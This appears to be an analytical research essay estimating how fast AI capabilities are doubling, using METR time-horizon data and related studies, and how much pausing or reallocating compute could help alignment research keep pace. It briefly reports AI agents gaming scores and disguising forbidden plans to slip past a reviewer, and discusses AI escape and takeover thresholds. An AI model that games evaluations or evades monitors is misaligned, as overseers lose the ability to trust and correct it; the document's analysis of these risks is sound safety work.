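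Capabilities research gives some idea of how much waiting limits the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relates that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast over the previous year as in the year before. She then estimates how much more researchers must have been getting done, using a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

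speed of research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, ten times the labour makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra thinks AI now gives Anthropic's researchers the equivalent of about ten times their unaided labour. Part of her reasoning is that the easier improvements are gone and the rest take more work. Staff informally report a factor of about 12.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence that a shortage of computing power would not stop gains from AI labour almost immediately, though he thinks it could later. The formula may be too generous for alignment, because it treats extra chips as a substitute for anything, even for experiments that have to be run in order.

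### Judging whether a result is right

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can tell which safety research is worth doing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

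Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. A stricter measure gives 83%, but Anthropic notes that it covers only 50 of the pairs.

Even 60% may overstate the best model's ability. If all 19 models had guessed at random on 92 pairs, the highest score would also have been about 60% on average. Stronger evidence of ability is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. Newer models have not improved on this result. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance.

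A model can evidently be very good at solving a stated problem but useless at predicting which safety proposals experts will like. The same month, three computer scientists credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind a fast new algorithm for finding the lowest-weight set of links that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

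The experts' preferences are an unreliable standard, though. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, but only for judgements they felt sure about. They were allotted about ten minutes per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. Part of the models' disagreement with the experts also looks fixable. Models gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, and when Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

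METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found nothing useful in the test-design task, but Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical argument is close to Carlsmith's conceptual research, the kind that is hardest to check. METR (2026) had also used a collection of rated conceptual arguments when it tested Opus 5.5 in September.

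There are few of these tasks, and models are improving at them, but the results are still consistent with those from TASTE. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, which would make it difficult to predict when AI can take over the judging.

People could keep judging the work while AI does the rest, but they might miss a lot. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it, because its results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then confidently build the next system on a mistake, whereas if they had found no solution, they would at least know it.

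A monitor caught Chen's agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In some, they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The researchers had hidden tests, fixed scores and access to the agents' reasoning, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Cheating could be harder to catch in conceptual research, which has no hidden tests.

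### How the delays add up

Suppose people spend ten weeks on one step of alignment research, with five weeks for thinking, three for waiting and two for judging. The table uses these invented figures and Sherburn's 2.3 for the saving in experiments.

| Who does the research | Thinking | Waiting | Judging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| AI that thinks ten times as fast | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 |
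| The same AI, needing 2.3 times fewer experiments | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 3.8 |
| The same AI, also judging reliably and ten times as fast | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

In the third row, alignment research goes 2.6 times as fast, and more than half of the remaining time is spent judging results. Capabilities researchers get the same help from AI, and they can often read their results off a score. If each step takes them five weeks of thinking, three of waiting and no judging, AI cuts the eight weeks to 1.8, making them 4.4 times as fast.

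In Soares's toy model, human researchers needed 25 years to solve alignment and had 26 before AGI arrived. At these speeds, alignment would take nine and a half years, but AGI would arrive in about six if capabilities depended only on research of this kind. Alignment would then be finished more than three years late instead of a year early. If AI could also do the judging, as in the last row, alignment would take five years and be finished in time.

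## How many doublings remain, and how long they last

Soares's toy model assumes a date for AGI. Estimating a real deadline with the formula for the months left requires a doubling time, a present horizon and a danger threshold. METR has measured the doubling time fairly well and the present horizon only roughly. Any figure for the threshold is close to a guess.

### METR's three estimates

METR has published three main estimates of the doubling time, each shorter than the one before.

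| Published | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3-fold | 170, few of them over eight hours |
| January 2026 | About 4.3 months, for models since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 228, with more long ones |
| November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10-fold | Far longer and more open-ended ones added |

Most of the tasks behind the first estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR needed harder ones as models improved. In January it added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones (*METR Time Horizons*). The November update added tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than these, along with the judgement tasks on which models do worse. The 3.6-month figure appears in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

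New tasks don't explain the whole change, because the doubling time was already falling before METR changed its task suite. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's earlier tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 210 days over the full record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026 the leading model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls guessing 24 hours that month, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A few weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. By November, according to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. The horizon therefore doubled three times in about a year, or about once every four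 months.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, because some of the recent gains came from rapidly increasing spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks that a computer can score. Developers could increase this spending so quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. The November estimate shows no slowdown so far.

### Why a 40-hour horizon is hard to measure

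METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. The interval for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, ran from under two hours to over 20. If the true figure was near 20, the longest time horizon among leading models has doubled only once since then, not three times. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable than the individual estimates, because models tend to do well and badly on the same tasks.

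The intervals are wide mainly because there were few long tasks. Cotra counted 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. A test can't measure how good a model is once the model can do most of the hardest tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The November suite should help, although someone still has to establish how long its tasks take people.

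A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. In a March analysis, METR (2026) removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the fall came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did very well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

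In the same analysis, METR found that a better model can get a worse score. When it edited the results of Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve fall more gradually and cross 50% at a longer task length, so removing them made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. But the same edit nearly doubled the horizon at 80% success.

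METR also doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people. Fithian notes that 29% of them have an expert's estimate instead of measured times, including most of the longest ones. METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out no cut at all or one as large as 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or less than two months of progress.

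Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the main researchers behind the measure points out that all the tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project alone, or only with the usual feedback from a manager. METR had no tasks in which the AI worked with a person, so the measure doesn't define which of these a three-year horizon means. Horizons also differ between fields. METR found that they were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

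### What horizon would be dangerous?

Researchers often use a work-month of 167 hours and a work-year of 2,000 hours as milestones, though not because either marks a point of danger. In 2025, METR extrapolated the trend to a work-month, which it expected models to reach in 2030. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the software business, extends the trend to a work-year.

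Other proposals are not stated in hours. Amodei said in September 2026 that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If models started at 40 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach between 130 and 400 hours in that time, a range that includes the work-month. This conversion covers only what one agent can do, while Amodei's fear also depends on how many agents there are and what faults they have.

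Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold based on the speed of progress. As Cotra explains, a model meets it when Anthropic sees or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. This threshold makes sense if the main worry is that humans will lose the time to react. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but crossing it doesn't mean that humans have lost control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

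At the other extreme, the January METR note mentions a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do any task that people can do, however long. If only such a system is dangerous, the threshold is infinite, and the formula never reaches it with a constant doubling time.

Even a researcher who was sure of the number of hours would have to choose a success rate. METR's fitted curve gives the horizon at any success rate p:

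horizon at p = H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

H is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as METR found in 2025, β is about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours then has these others:

| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 10% | 510 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 98% | 26 minutes |

An AI system that people would shut down after one failed attempt to escape might need to be 98% reliable. If thousands of copies can each try without anyone noticing, 10% reliability is more than enough. Going from 10% to 98% reliability on the same tasks takes about ten doublings, or three years at the current pace. Estimates at very high and very low reliability are rough, because METR fits the whole curve of success rate against task length with two parameters and can't measure its ends separately.

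A threshold in hours also doesn't account for defences. METR's tasks have no opponent, while an AI that tried to escape would have to get past people and monitors. Better security could therefore raise the threshold without any change in the models. There is too little evidence to favour a work-month, a work-year or any other figure, but these two differ enough to show how the choice of threshold affects the deadline.

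### The months left

This table starts from 40 hours and applies each of METR's doubling times.

| Assumed danger threshold | Doublings left | Months at 3.6 each | Months at 4.3 each | Months at 7 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 167 hours | 2.1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Work-year, 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 | 24 | 40 |

Counting from November 2026, models would reach a horizon of one work-month in the summer of 2027 at the current pace, or early in 2028 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. METR's original forecast of 2030 for a work-month now looks late even at the older pace, because the horizon grew so much in 2026. Models would reach a work-year between the summer of 2028 and the spring of 2030.

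Someone who distrusts the new measurement might start from 16 hours, the most that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. The thresholds are then 3.4 and 7.0 doublings away, or 12 and 25 months at the current pace. The lower starting point adds about five months to each deadline.

### Shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks the starting point is wrong by much more than that. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the work their own staff give it. To compare this data with METR's tests, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

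For the most capable models in September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central real-world estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to messy work. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can score, so they tend to leave out the vaguer parts of a job.

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

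A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which would take 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the gap stayed the same size, AI would reach any given length of real task that much later than METR's trend implies. With a 133-fold gap, the delay would be about 25 months.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of an 80% success rate. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose nobody could do 15% of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand over, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others. On METR's curve, the horizon at 94% is a fifth of the horizon at 80%, so a small share of impossible tasks could make the measured horizon five times shorter. METR's tasks are less likely to have this problem, since people have completed most of them.

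The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours. GPT-6 Astra's work week is 16 times as long, or four doublings.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the METR-based extrapolation. If that continues, each remaining doubling for real work will take longer than 3.6 months.

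OpenAI's other figures don't show this. Its agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's tests, the 50% horizon grew 3.4-fold in those seven months, doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's pace. Perhaps agents are improving quickly at tasks they used to fail, but more slowly at doing easier tasks without mistakes. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents as the agents improved, and seven months is a short record.

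A shorter real-world horizon doesn't obviously make the world safer, either. The swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a generation of models that did poorly by Naam's measure. If a model with a 167-hour horizon in METR's tests could escape human control, it could still escape if its horizon in office work turned out to be five hours. The present horizon and the threshold for escape would shrink by the same factor, so the number of doublings between them would stay the same. Naam's figures imply a later danger only if the threshold refers to real work, for example because taking control would require months of messy projects.

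### Other objections to the measure

A second criticism of the 80% horizons is that METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that unusually hard tasks pull the horizon down more than unusually easy ones push it up, so METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The post adds that correcting this delays forecasts by no more than about a year. This is consistent with the current pace, at which a tenfold increase (3.3 doublings) takes 12 months.

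ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates task lengths, but if someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. Counting these failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, which brings the deadline forward by one or two months.

The true doubling time might be shorter than METR's estimate if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they would with the usual testers, and METR would underestimate the horizons of the newest models, which depend most on hard tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this, but has asked METR for the data that would settle it.

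Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which might also affect the pace. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so its successors had nearly three easy doublings ahead of them. But leading models had passed 30 minutes well before the end of 2025. Between five and 40 hours, longer tasks are harder, so those easy doublings can't explain the growth over that range. Fithian doesn't dispute that the growth is exponential.

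*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate is a strange standard for comparing AI with them. By the proposed measure, the doubling time is 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period, and models reach human level on tasks of any length in roughly 2026 or 2027.

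Some of this speed comes from the measure itself, which defines a model's longest task as the length at which its success curve crosses the human one. When two gently sloping curves are close together, a small improvement in one moves the crossing a long way, and once the model is better at every length, the curves don't cross. The measure is useful if an AI becomes dangerous when it outperforms its human opponents. But its doublings are not the same as METR's, so 1.9 months is the wrong doubling time for a calculation that starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours.

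### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that the doublings are getting shorter comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The main estimate, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

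When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the lower figure understates Anthropic's real progress.

METR is confident that growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

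Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Like the time horizon, the estimate mainly concerns tasks with clear answers.

Index scores and time horizons measure different things, but if both sped up by a factor of 1.9, a doubling time of 4.3 months before the acceleration would fall to 2.3 months. Models would then reach a work-month in less than five months and a work-year in 13 months. With the figure for all developers, the doubling time would be 3.1 months, close to the 3.6 that METR measured. METR's figure already includes at least some of the acceleration, so halving it to 1.8 months would count that acceleration twice.

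Cotra is more concerned about what comes next. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The effect on the time horizon depends on how quickly the doublings shorten. If the first one takes 3.6 months and each takes 10% less time than the one before, models reach a work-month in 7.0 months instead of 7.4, and a work-year in 16 instead of 20. The times then form a series with a finite sum:

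3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, every threshold, however high, is at most three years away. If each takes 20% less time, the limit is 18 months. Data on past models are barely enough to distinguish either case from a steady pace. According to METR's January note, changing the assumption about later doublings in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

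Davidson thinks the process might not continue. Computing power for experiments could later run short, and some improvements may work only in larger models, which developers can't train without more chips. But part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and he takes this as evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought. He now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he did before reading METR's assessment. He also thinks an explosion in capabilities after that is somewhat more likely, but far from inevitable.

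The next table applies these objections to the work-year, which is 20 months away at a steady 3.6 months per doubling.

| Objection or assumption | What it changes | Months to a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3 (ErnestScribbler) | Starting horizon | 16 to 25 |
| Real-world horizons are 33 times shorter, a constant gap (Naam) | Starting horizon | 38 |
| The real-world gap keeps growing (Naam) | Doubling time | More than 38 |
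| Anthropic's acceleration applies to all leading models (METR) | Doubling time | 13 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Doubling time | 16 |

A shorter starting horizon adds the same number of months to the time needed to reach any threshold, so it matters most, proportionally, for close ones. Naam's 33-fold gap would more than triple the time to a work-month but not quite double the time to a work-year. A different doubling time has a larger effect the further away the threshold is. If danger arises only at very long horizons, how long the later doublings take therefore matters more than what GPT-6 Astra can do today.

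### Past research measured in doublings

Past alignment research looks slower when measured in capability doublings than in years. The table converts the length of several periods of that research into doublings, at 3.6 months each. It also shows the time horizon that models would reach if they started at 40 hours and the same research took as long again.

| Research | Months it took | Doublings at today's pace | Horizon at the end |
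|---|---|---|---|
| First circuits to SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | 50 | 14 | 300 work-years |
| Toy models of superposition to SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet | 20 | 5.6 | Just under a work-year |
| Debate on paper to strong AI debaters | 69 | 19 | 12,000 work-years |
| Obfuscated arguments to prover-estimator debate | At least 50 | At least 14 | At least 300 work-years |
| Strong AI debaters to tests against simple alternatives | 5 | 1.4 | 105 hours |

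Horizons of thousands of work-years don't mean much, and nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But two or three of these research periods combined would take longer than models would need to reach any threshold that people have seriously discussed. Only the 20 months of work on sparse autoencoders and the five months of tests on debate would finish before models reached a horizon of one work-year, and only the debate tests would finish before models reached one work-month.

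A slower pace doesn't change the comparison much. At seven months per doubling, the 50 months between the first circuits and SAEs on a commercial model contain seven doublings, more than the 5.6 needed to get from 40 hours to a work-year. Soares's 25-year chain spans 83 doublings at today's pace and 43 at the older seven-month pace.

These conversions assume that the next programme will take as long as the last, but it could be faster because much of the earlier delay was avoidable and AI should help. If AI made alignment research 2.6 times as fast, as in the invented example of a ten-week research step, a 50-month programme would take 19 months, or 5.3 doublings. It would finish about a month before models reached work-year tasks, but about a year after they reached work-month tasks.

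Faster progress in AI would also have shortened the wait for models that could argue. The 69 months before the first strong result with AI debaters contained about ten doublings at the seven-month pace, and ten doublings now take three years. If another oversight method needs models as far beyond today's as GPT-4-Turbo was beyond those of 2018, researchers will wait much less time to test it than they did for debate.

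If the danger threshold is six doublings away, research that needs ten more doublings before it can start will come too late however long each doubling takes, because slowing capabilities delays the useful models as much as the dangerous ones. A longer doubling time would help research that can start on today's models, because it would give that research the months it needs.

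## How much research time a slowdown would buy

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities to give safety work more calendar time. Amodei hopes it will add a year or two, while Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants many years. The steps Anthropic has taken or proposed so far would add much less than either.

### Waiting periods and training pauses

In November Amodei called a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, in addition to the six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training.

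Lifland reports forecasts for each measure from the AI Futures Project's model. The longer waiting period would delay a superhuman AI researcher, which could fully automate AI research, by about 2 months. It would delay top-expert-level AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work, by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day period would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. The six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days.

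These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining pause is slightly too low. The figures for the longer waiting period are generous, because they are based on the assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Postponing a training run by six weeks delays AI progress by only days because the rest of the company's research continues. When the run starts, it presumably benefits from methods improved during those six weeks. A waiting period has a larger effect because developers have to build each model with help from an older one.

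The table sets these delays beside research that took about as long.

| Slowdown | Time added | Research of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Part of one three-week training run |
| 14-day waiting period | 2 to 4 weeks | One three-week training run |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | 2 to 5 months | Testing strong AI debaters against simple alternatives (5 months) |
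| Amodei's goal | 1 to 2 years | Toy models of superposition to SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet (20 months) |
| AI Futures Project's goal | Many years | Obfuscated arguments to prover-estimator debate (at least 50 months) |

Added time matters most when it lets a programme finish before the danger threshold. With AI help, the 50-month programme takes 19 months, and it would finish about a year after the work-month threshold. An extra year would let it finish just in time, while an extra five months would leave it about seven months late.

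The estimates leave out the head start that a waiting period would give alignment researchers. As Amodei describes it, the rule restricts only capabilities work, so alignment researchers could use each new model two or three months before capabilities researchers could. If AI systems do most of the research, that head start may matter more than the delay.

### A limit on how fast safety knowledge can grow

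Counting months doesn't measure how much researchers achieve in each one. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a mathematical model that includes this. It covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to top-expert-level AI, which lasts 18 months if nobody slows down. Gan asks whether a government could keep the danger below a fixed monthly ceiling without delaying any capability by more than 12 months, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up.

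The model measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which people irreversibly lose control of AI if they haven't already. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous:

hazard = hazard without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

The hazard halves whenever S grows by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Without any safety knowledge, the strongest model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, or about a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or a 4.8% chance. The hazard without safety knowledge is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

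At full speed, the lab spends half its computing power on capabilities research, 45% on serving customers and 5% on safety. One halving then takes about eight months. Putting all the computing power into safety multiplies that 5% by 20, but Gan assumes that it makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Half of ordinary learning, such as what a lab learns by watching its models in use, needs no dedicated computing power and doesn't speed up. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

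0.5 + 0.5 × √20 = 2.74

That is about the same return as a λ of 0.34 in the economists' model of research, close to the estimate from computer chess. One halving now takes 2.9 months, and all the necessary halvings take at least 17.2 months. The lab can't shorten that minimum by pausing, slowing down or reordering the research, so it is much like Soares's serial chains, although far shorter.

The lab has 30 months, consisting of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay. If a is the productivity of safety research, with 1 as the scenario's own value, the condition is

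17.2 / a ≤ 30, so a must be at least 0.57

If research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the halvings take more than 34 months, and no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

### Learning first and then replaying development

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the more capable models. Gan therefore works out a policy that leaves some. For the first 12 months, the lab stops improving capabilities and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops capabilities on the same schedule it would have followed at full speed, but exactly a year later.

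In the scenario, the lab's computing power doubles every six months. After a year the lab has four times as much, so it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It uses the other seven-eighths for safety during the remaining 18 months.

This policy satisfies both limits if productivity is at least 0.69. It needs more than 0.57 mainly because training a stronger model is itself dangerous, which adds one halving to the 5.8. Slightly slower learning during the replay accounts for the rest of the gap. For productivities between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor show that none exists.

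At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. At a productivity of 1, it leaves a 2% chance, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would receive no service for 30 months. A government that could rule out any productivity below 1 could choose a less disruptive version, with 7.5 months of learning followed by a replay in which customers get 39% of the computing power. That version would also leave a risk of about 8%.

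In this scenario, a year is enough, as Amodei hopes, but only if capabilities stand still and every chip is used for safety work during that year, and most chips still are for the following 18 months. A company that only postponed its next model by a year would learn much less.

### Judgements, not measurements

Gan took the scenario's main numbers, which are judgments rather than measurements, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The project estimated that full-speed development would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader.

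The productivity of safety research matters most, and the value used for it in the scenario is also based on a judgement. The AI Futures Project estimated that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats this fall as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of ordinary safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to produce it.

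The model can't show that a year of research would make AI much safer, because something close to that is one of its assumptions. It does show how much its results depend on that assumption. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard.

Other inputs affect the required productivities less. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. At these lower risks, the required productivities stay the same as long as the ceiling falls in proportion. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the two required productivities fall from 0.57 and 0.69 to 0.50 and 0.59.

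The results are more sensitive to how long knowledge stays useful. If half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the strongest ones, learning first and then replaying requires a productivity of 1.07, slightly more than the scenario provides. Amodei's argument is also weaker if knowledge from earlier models stops applying to later ones.

Soares would probably object to Gan's assumption that knowledge grows smoothly. In Gan's model, every month removes some of the hazard, but 30 months of work on one of Soares's 25-year chains achieves nothing. Work on monitoring and training environments seems closer to Gan's model, and the search for a theory of goals seems closer to Soares's.

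### Early or late

Whether to spend extra research time now or wait for better models depends partly on when the danger comes. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of full-speed development. A pause therefore helps most at the start, when the current model is fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead. From about month 16, pausing to do ordinary safety research does more harm than good, because the model already in use is so dangerous that waiting adds more danger than the research removes. This supports Soares's warning against planning to race ahead until AI is almost too dangerous and do the research then.

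Delaying a pause could help if better models make safety research more productive. Gan tested this for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves computing power from capabilities research to safety research. If productivity triples over the period but all knowledge remains useful, the lab should still pause at once. If half the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time to start is a little after month nine. A pause starting then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, only about three more than the 44.8 from an immediate pause.

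A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines how a lab should spread its safety spending over time. It assumes the lab can take extra computing power for safety from its customers rather than from capabilities research, so that no capability arrives late. Under the basic assumptions, the ratio of safety's share of computing power to the customers' share should be highest at the start and then fall by at least 10% a month.

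The earlier safety knowledge arrives, the more danger it protects people from. Customers also lose less at the start, because the models are weaker and each percentage point is fewer chips. Doing more safety research early could be the wrong choice if the research later became much more productive. In the scenario, it would have to become more than three times as productive, and even that might not be enough.

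Spending early lowers the risk from 75% to 51% for a sacrifice equal to about two months of customer services. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the same sacrifice lowers it to 14%. The best policy Gan tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one percentage point more for the same sacrifice.

A developer could therefore make considerable progress by using the existing months better, without gaining any calendar time. These results rest on the same productivity assumption as before. They also concern fairly small sacrifices, and a 51% risk of catastrophe is still terrible.

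### Computing power grows during a slowdown

One objection to slowing down is that developers keep acquiring chips. They can use these to catch up, so a slowdown may gain much less time than its length suggests. Gan's scenario gives a formula for the length of the whole period when the lab spends a constant share x of its computing power on capabilities research:

months = 12 × log2(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 / x))

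| Share for capabilities research | Length of the period | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | None |
| 25% | 22 months | 4 months |
| 7.7% | 30 months | 12 months |
| 1.6% | 42 months | 24 months |

Halving the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research gains only four months. Amodei wants a year or two. The lab would have to cut that share by about 85% to gain one year, or by about 97% to gain two.

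A complete pause has the same weakness if the lab then goes back to giving half its computing power to capabilities research. After a 12-month pause at the start, the lab has four times as much computing power as before, so it reaches top-expert-level AI only about five months late. The replay policy keeps the full year of delay because it holds capabilities research to its original schedule and uses the extra chips for safety.

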